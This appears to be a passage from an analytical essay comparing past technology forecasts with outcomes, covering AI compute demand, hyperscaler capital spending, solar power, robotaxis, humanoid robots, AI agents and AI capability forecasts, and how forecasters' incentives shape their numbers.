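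A similar claim made today fails a simple arithmetic check. In a video described in Wallstreetcn's *两年前所有人都笑老黄，现在AI“10亿倍增长”真的来了*, the technology investor Brad Gerstner says that Jensen Huang's prediction of a billionfold rise in demand for running AI models has proved correct. His evidence is that the world will use 47 quadrillion tokens this year. A billionth of that is 47 million tokens, about as much text as 350 long novels. The world was using far more than that two years earlier, so demand has grown very fast but can't have grown a billionfold.

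A famous 1999 forecast of computing's electricity use was also wrong. In Forbes, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that half of the American grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8% of the country's electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that this estimate was roughly eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the realistic figure. American data centres used about 1.5% of the country's electricity in 2006 and 4.4% in 2023.

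Forecasts for self-driving cars were wrong by years. In 2018 Google's sister company Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its driverless service in the first two years of production, but in late 2025 its whole fleet was about 2,500 cars. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a paid service in June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and an employee in each one to monitor it. Driverless taxis now exist, so these predictions were wrong about timing and scale, not about whether the technology could work.

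### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known underestimate is of solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency's main scenario had it reaching 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied growth of 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%. Later scenarios repeated the mistake, typically showing yearly installations staying near their current level when they soon rose again. The agency presented these as scenarios based on existing policies, but many readers treated them as forecasts.

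Analysts have made a similar mistake in forecasting spending by the large cloud companies. *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) gives the early forecasts in the table below. The results for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2026 figure is the midpoint of the companies' October guidance.

| Year | Forecast in September 2024 | Forecast near the start of the year | Actual or guided | Above the start-of-year forecast |
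|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | $200 billion | $251 billion | 25% |
| 2025 | $253 billion | $280 billion | $416 billion | 49% |
| 2026 | $284 billion | $527 billion | $730 billion | 39% |

The last figures cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the forecasts may also include Oracle, in which case the analysts missed by even more. The September 2024 forecast for 2026 was too low by a factor of more than 2.5.

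Analysts repeatedly expected growth in AI companies' spending to slow, and it didn't. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, while actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. In December 2025 analysts expected quarterly growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but it was 84% in the third quarter.

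Forecasters who knew about the pattern still guessed too low. Estimates from the credit-research firm CreditSights for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus, but the companies' guidance for 2026 was higher still. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (2026) raises the firm's total for five companies to about $750 billion, from $620 billion a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Goldman Sachs expected spending to grow 17% in 2027, to $629 billion. By September the bank's forecast for 2027 was $1.2 trillion.

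Dell'Oro, which counts data-centre spending worldwide, did no better. It forecast growth of more than 30% for 2025, according to Converge Digest. Spending actually grew 57%, to $726 billion, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). Dell'Oro had expected yearly spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029 and now expects it to reach that level in 2026.

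Even the companies underestimated their own spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest began 2026 planning to spend a little over $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised their guidance by about $90 billion. More expensive memory explains part of the increase.

Extending the past growth rate would have worked better than analysts' forecasts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends the growth rate since 2023, about 70% a year, and projects $770 billion in capital spending by five companies in 2026. Analysts were forecasting less at the time, but the consensus for those five is now $794 billion.

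But the same method fails when growth changes direction. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has yearly figures back to 2020, which can be used to test forecasts that always assume the previous year's growth rate.

| Year | Last year's growth repeated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $193 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $149 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $416 billion |
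| 2026 | $718 billion | $777 billion (estimate) |

The forecaster's estimate would have been 25% too high in 2023, when spending fell slightly, and 38% too low in 2024, when it jumped. The method looks accurate only in the two years after that. Its recent success is good evidence that the boom has been steady, but doesn't indicate when it will end.

Vanguard's consensus figures are almost flat from 2027 to 2030, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year. They closely resemble the energy agency's old solar projections, which is a reason to suspect another underestimate. But solar panels kept getting cheaper and buyers could count on subsidies for much of that period, whereas the cloud companies have nearly used up their spare cash.

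Some investors have begun to cut their forecasts. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes Stephanie Link of the wealth manager Hightower, who had expected $7 trillion of data-centre spending by 2030 and now thinks it may be $3 trillion to $4 trillion. That is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year if spread evenly over 2027 to 2030. The consensus forecast for a few large companies totals $4.6 trillion over the same four years. For Link to be right, spending would have to fall soon, which few analysts forecast after three years of upward revisions.

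### Targets that have fallen due

Marc Benioff wanted Salesforce's customers to have a billion agents by the end of the company's 2026 financial year, which closed on 31 January 2026. In December 2025 Salesforce reported about 18,500 deals for its agent product, Agentforce, roughly half of them paid. Reaching a billion would have required an average of about 54,000 agents per deal. IDC counted 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025.

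Benioff missed his original target by a wide margin on any definition close to IDC's. The target didn't specify a unit, which is one reason nobody had to announce a failure.

Tesla's targets for its Optimus robot were easier to check. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 that year, though he thought the actual number was more likely to be several thousand. In March he told employees to expect about 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, less than a tenth of the 5,000 he gave in March. That estimate may leave out robots that Tesla kept for itself, but Tesla would have needed thousands of those to reach 5,000.

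The 2026 target looks no closer to being met. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year. By Smart Analytics Global's count, Chinese companies shipped 97% of the total in the first half, so Tesla and all other makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 robots.

During the same two years, the humanoid robot industry as a whole beat most outside forecasts, including Morgan Stanley's. Musk was right that production was about to rise steeply, but the increase came from AgiBot and Unitree rather than Tesla. A company missing its own target is therefore weak evidence against a forecast for the whole industry.

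### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compares forecasts about AI with what happened over the following year and a half. The forecasts come from his own March 2025 article, a forecasting panel he joined that August, surveys, and statements by company leaders. The panel asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) the same questions.

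| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
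| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

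Todd doesn't calculate a single accuracy score for each group, and his questions overlap. One improvement in models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks together, so three underestimates may be one mistake. The timing of his review also favours his conclusion. In October, he could already mark a forecast for the end of 2026 as too low if AI had passed it, but he had to wait until the year ended to mark one as too high. The forecasts he could already count as wrong were therefore mostly cautious ones.

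He forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion in late autumn, so his forecast will probably prove too high, although $131 billion is within the range he gave.

The AI 2027 scenario overestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve but underestimated revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

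Company leaders fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's online tracker, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026, five of its predictions had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses include Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

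The tracker covers the most prominent predictions and marks each as right or wrong on its deadline, whereas Todd asks how late they were. The tracker therefore counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure, while Todd would treat it as a near miss. A six-month delay may matter little to someone deciding when to build a power station, but it can be decisive for an investor with a loan to repay. Five predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate.

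### Does that record carry over to agents and robots?

Todd's review is good evidence that people underestimate how quickly AI models improve and how much customers will pay for them. The errors were larger for test scores than for everyday use. The best FrontierMath score was about three times Todd's forecast, but AI's share of work tasks was only about 1.4 times what most people had predicted. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

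This pattern is partly due to the forecast of work tasks looking only a few months ahead, which gave it less time to go wrong. Another plausible reason is that a laboratory can release a better model to everyone on the same day, while a company that wants to use it has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Revenue is an even poorer guide to the number of agents. AI companies can sell ten times as much because existing customers use their models more, without anyone setting up another agent. The connected-devices forecast is probably a closer comparison, because it also counted small, cheap units that businesses would use throughout their operations, and vendors made it before anyone had agreed on what to count. Agents could spread faster than sensors did, since software costs almost nothing to copy and needs no physical installation. But IDC's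 forecast requires growth of 130% a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with only 15% a year for Cisco's.

How credible robot forecasts look depends on whether we compare robots to solar panels or to robotaxis. Solar panels already worked well in 2009, but high prices held them back. Once factories made them cheaper, sales rose faster than almost anyone expected. Companies could afford to build robotaxis but could not make them reliable enough to drive without supervision, and building more of them did little to fix that.

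Humanoids meant to replace workers are currently more like robotaxis than solar panels, because their need for human help matters more than their price. The solar comparison fits better when the buyer is a laboratory or an events company, which can tolerate frequent failures. Such buyers account for most recent shipments, so although the industry has beaten forecasts for 2026, this shows little about demand from factories. If the reliability problem were solved, the solar comparison would become the better one overall, and forecasts for the 2040s that now look extravagant could turn out to be too low.

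### Incentives and the largest number

Many of the inflated forecasts came from organisations that stood to gain from them. Ericsson and Cisco sold equipment for connecting devices, and WorldCom sold network capacity. The Greening Earth Society, a group set up by an association of coal buyers and suppliers, published the report behind Huber and Mills's article on electricity. Microsoft, which sponsored IDC's agent forecast, also stands to gain from it.

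People with a stake in the spending can exaggerate current figures as well as forecasts. theCUBE Research examined Huang's statement on an August 2025 earnings call that the four largest cloud companies were spending about $600 billion that year. Analysts' estimates totaled $417 billion even with Oracle included, and the four companies actually spent $416 billion. Huang may have meant a wider group, since Dell'Oro's worldwide total was $726 billion, but listeners had no way to know that.

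Studies have found that share analysts tend to favour their own bank's clients. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) compared recommendations of newly listed companies and found that shares did worse when the recommendation came from the bank that had handled the listing. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found that analysts at such banks gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but similar forecasts of near-term earnings. This difference makes sense because errors in near-term forecasts soon become obvious.

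Market forecasts in the business press have a poor record too. Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson (1986) reviewed about 90 forecasts of fast-growing markets from the 1960s and 1970s. Roughly half failed, often because the forecasters were too impressed by a new technology.

Analysts have underestimated data-centre spending, even though their banks earn fees from financing it. One likely reason is that they rely on the companies' guidance, and the companies have little to gain from announcing a huge budget early. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after the company raised its 2026 spending plan in July. Investors reward companies for predicting high sales but often punish them for predicting high costs, so the same executives may give high forecasts for the number of agents and low ones for next year's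 capital spending.

That analysis also found that estimates of the five largest cloud companies' spending in their 2027 financial years had risen by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. So analysts were raising their spending estimates well before the AI boom, though by much less.

Large numbers also get more attention even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten unbiased forecasters estimate the number of agents in 2030, and each is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The largest of the ten forecasts will usually be nearly three times the true number, and the largest of 30 would be about four times the true number. If journalists, conference speakers and sales teams all quote the largest forecast, the public will hear a badly inflated figure even though the forecasts were right on average.

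The same selection can exaggerate how far past forecasts fell short. Kindig, whose firm owned Nvidia shares, emphasises that 2026 spending guidance was 158% above forecasts from September 2024. Further down, she also reports that it was 39% above forecasts from November 2025. Both figures are correct, and the larger one better supports buying shares in chip companies.

Readers still can't assume that a source with a financial interest is wrong. Chip and cloud companies see their customers' orders months before anyone else, and the optimists among them have predicted spending since 2024 more accurately than most independent analysts. Forecasters with no chips to sell also make mistakes. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the record of a prominent critic of the industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22%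 in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

Outsiders can sometimes test a self-interested statement against what customers do. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, said in November 2026 that his company was "largely sold out through 2027". He has good reason to say so, since CoreWeave plans to borrow at least another $4 billion. But Thoelcke also reports that prices for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, and that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. Customers would probably not pay more for old chips if there were plenty of new ones to rent.
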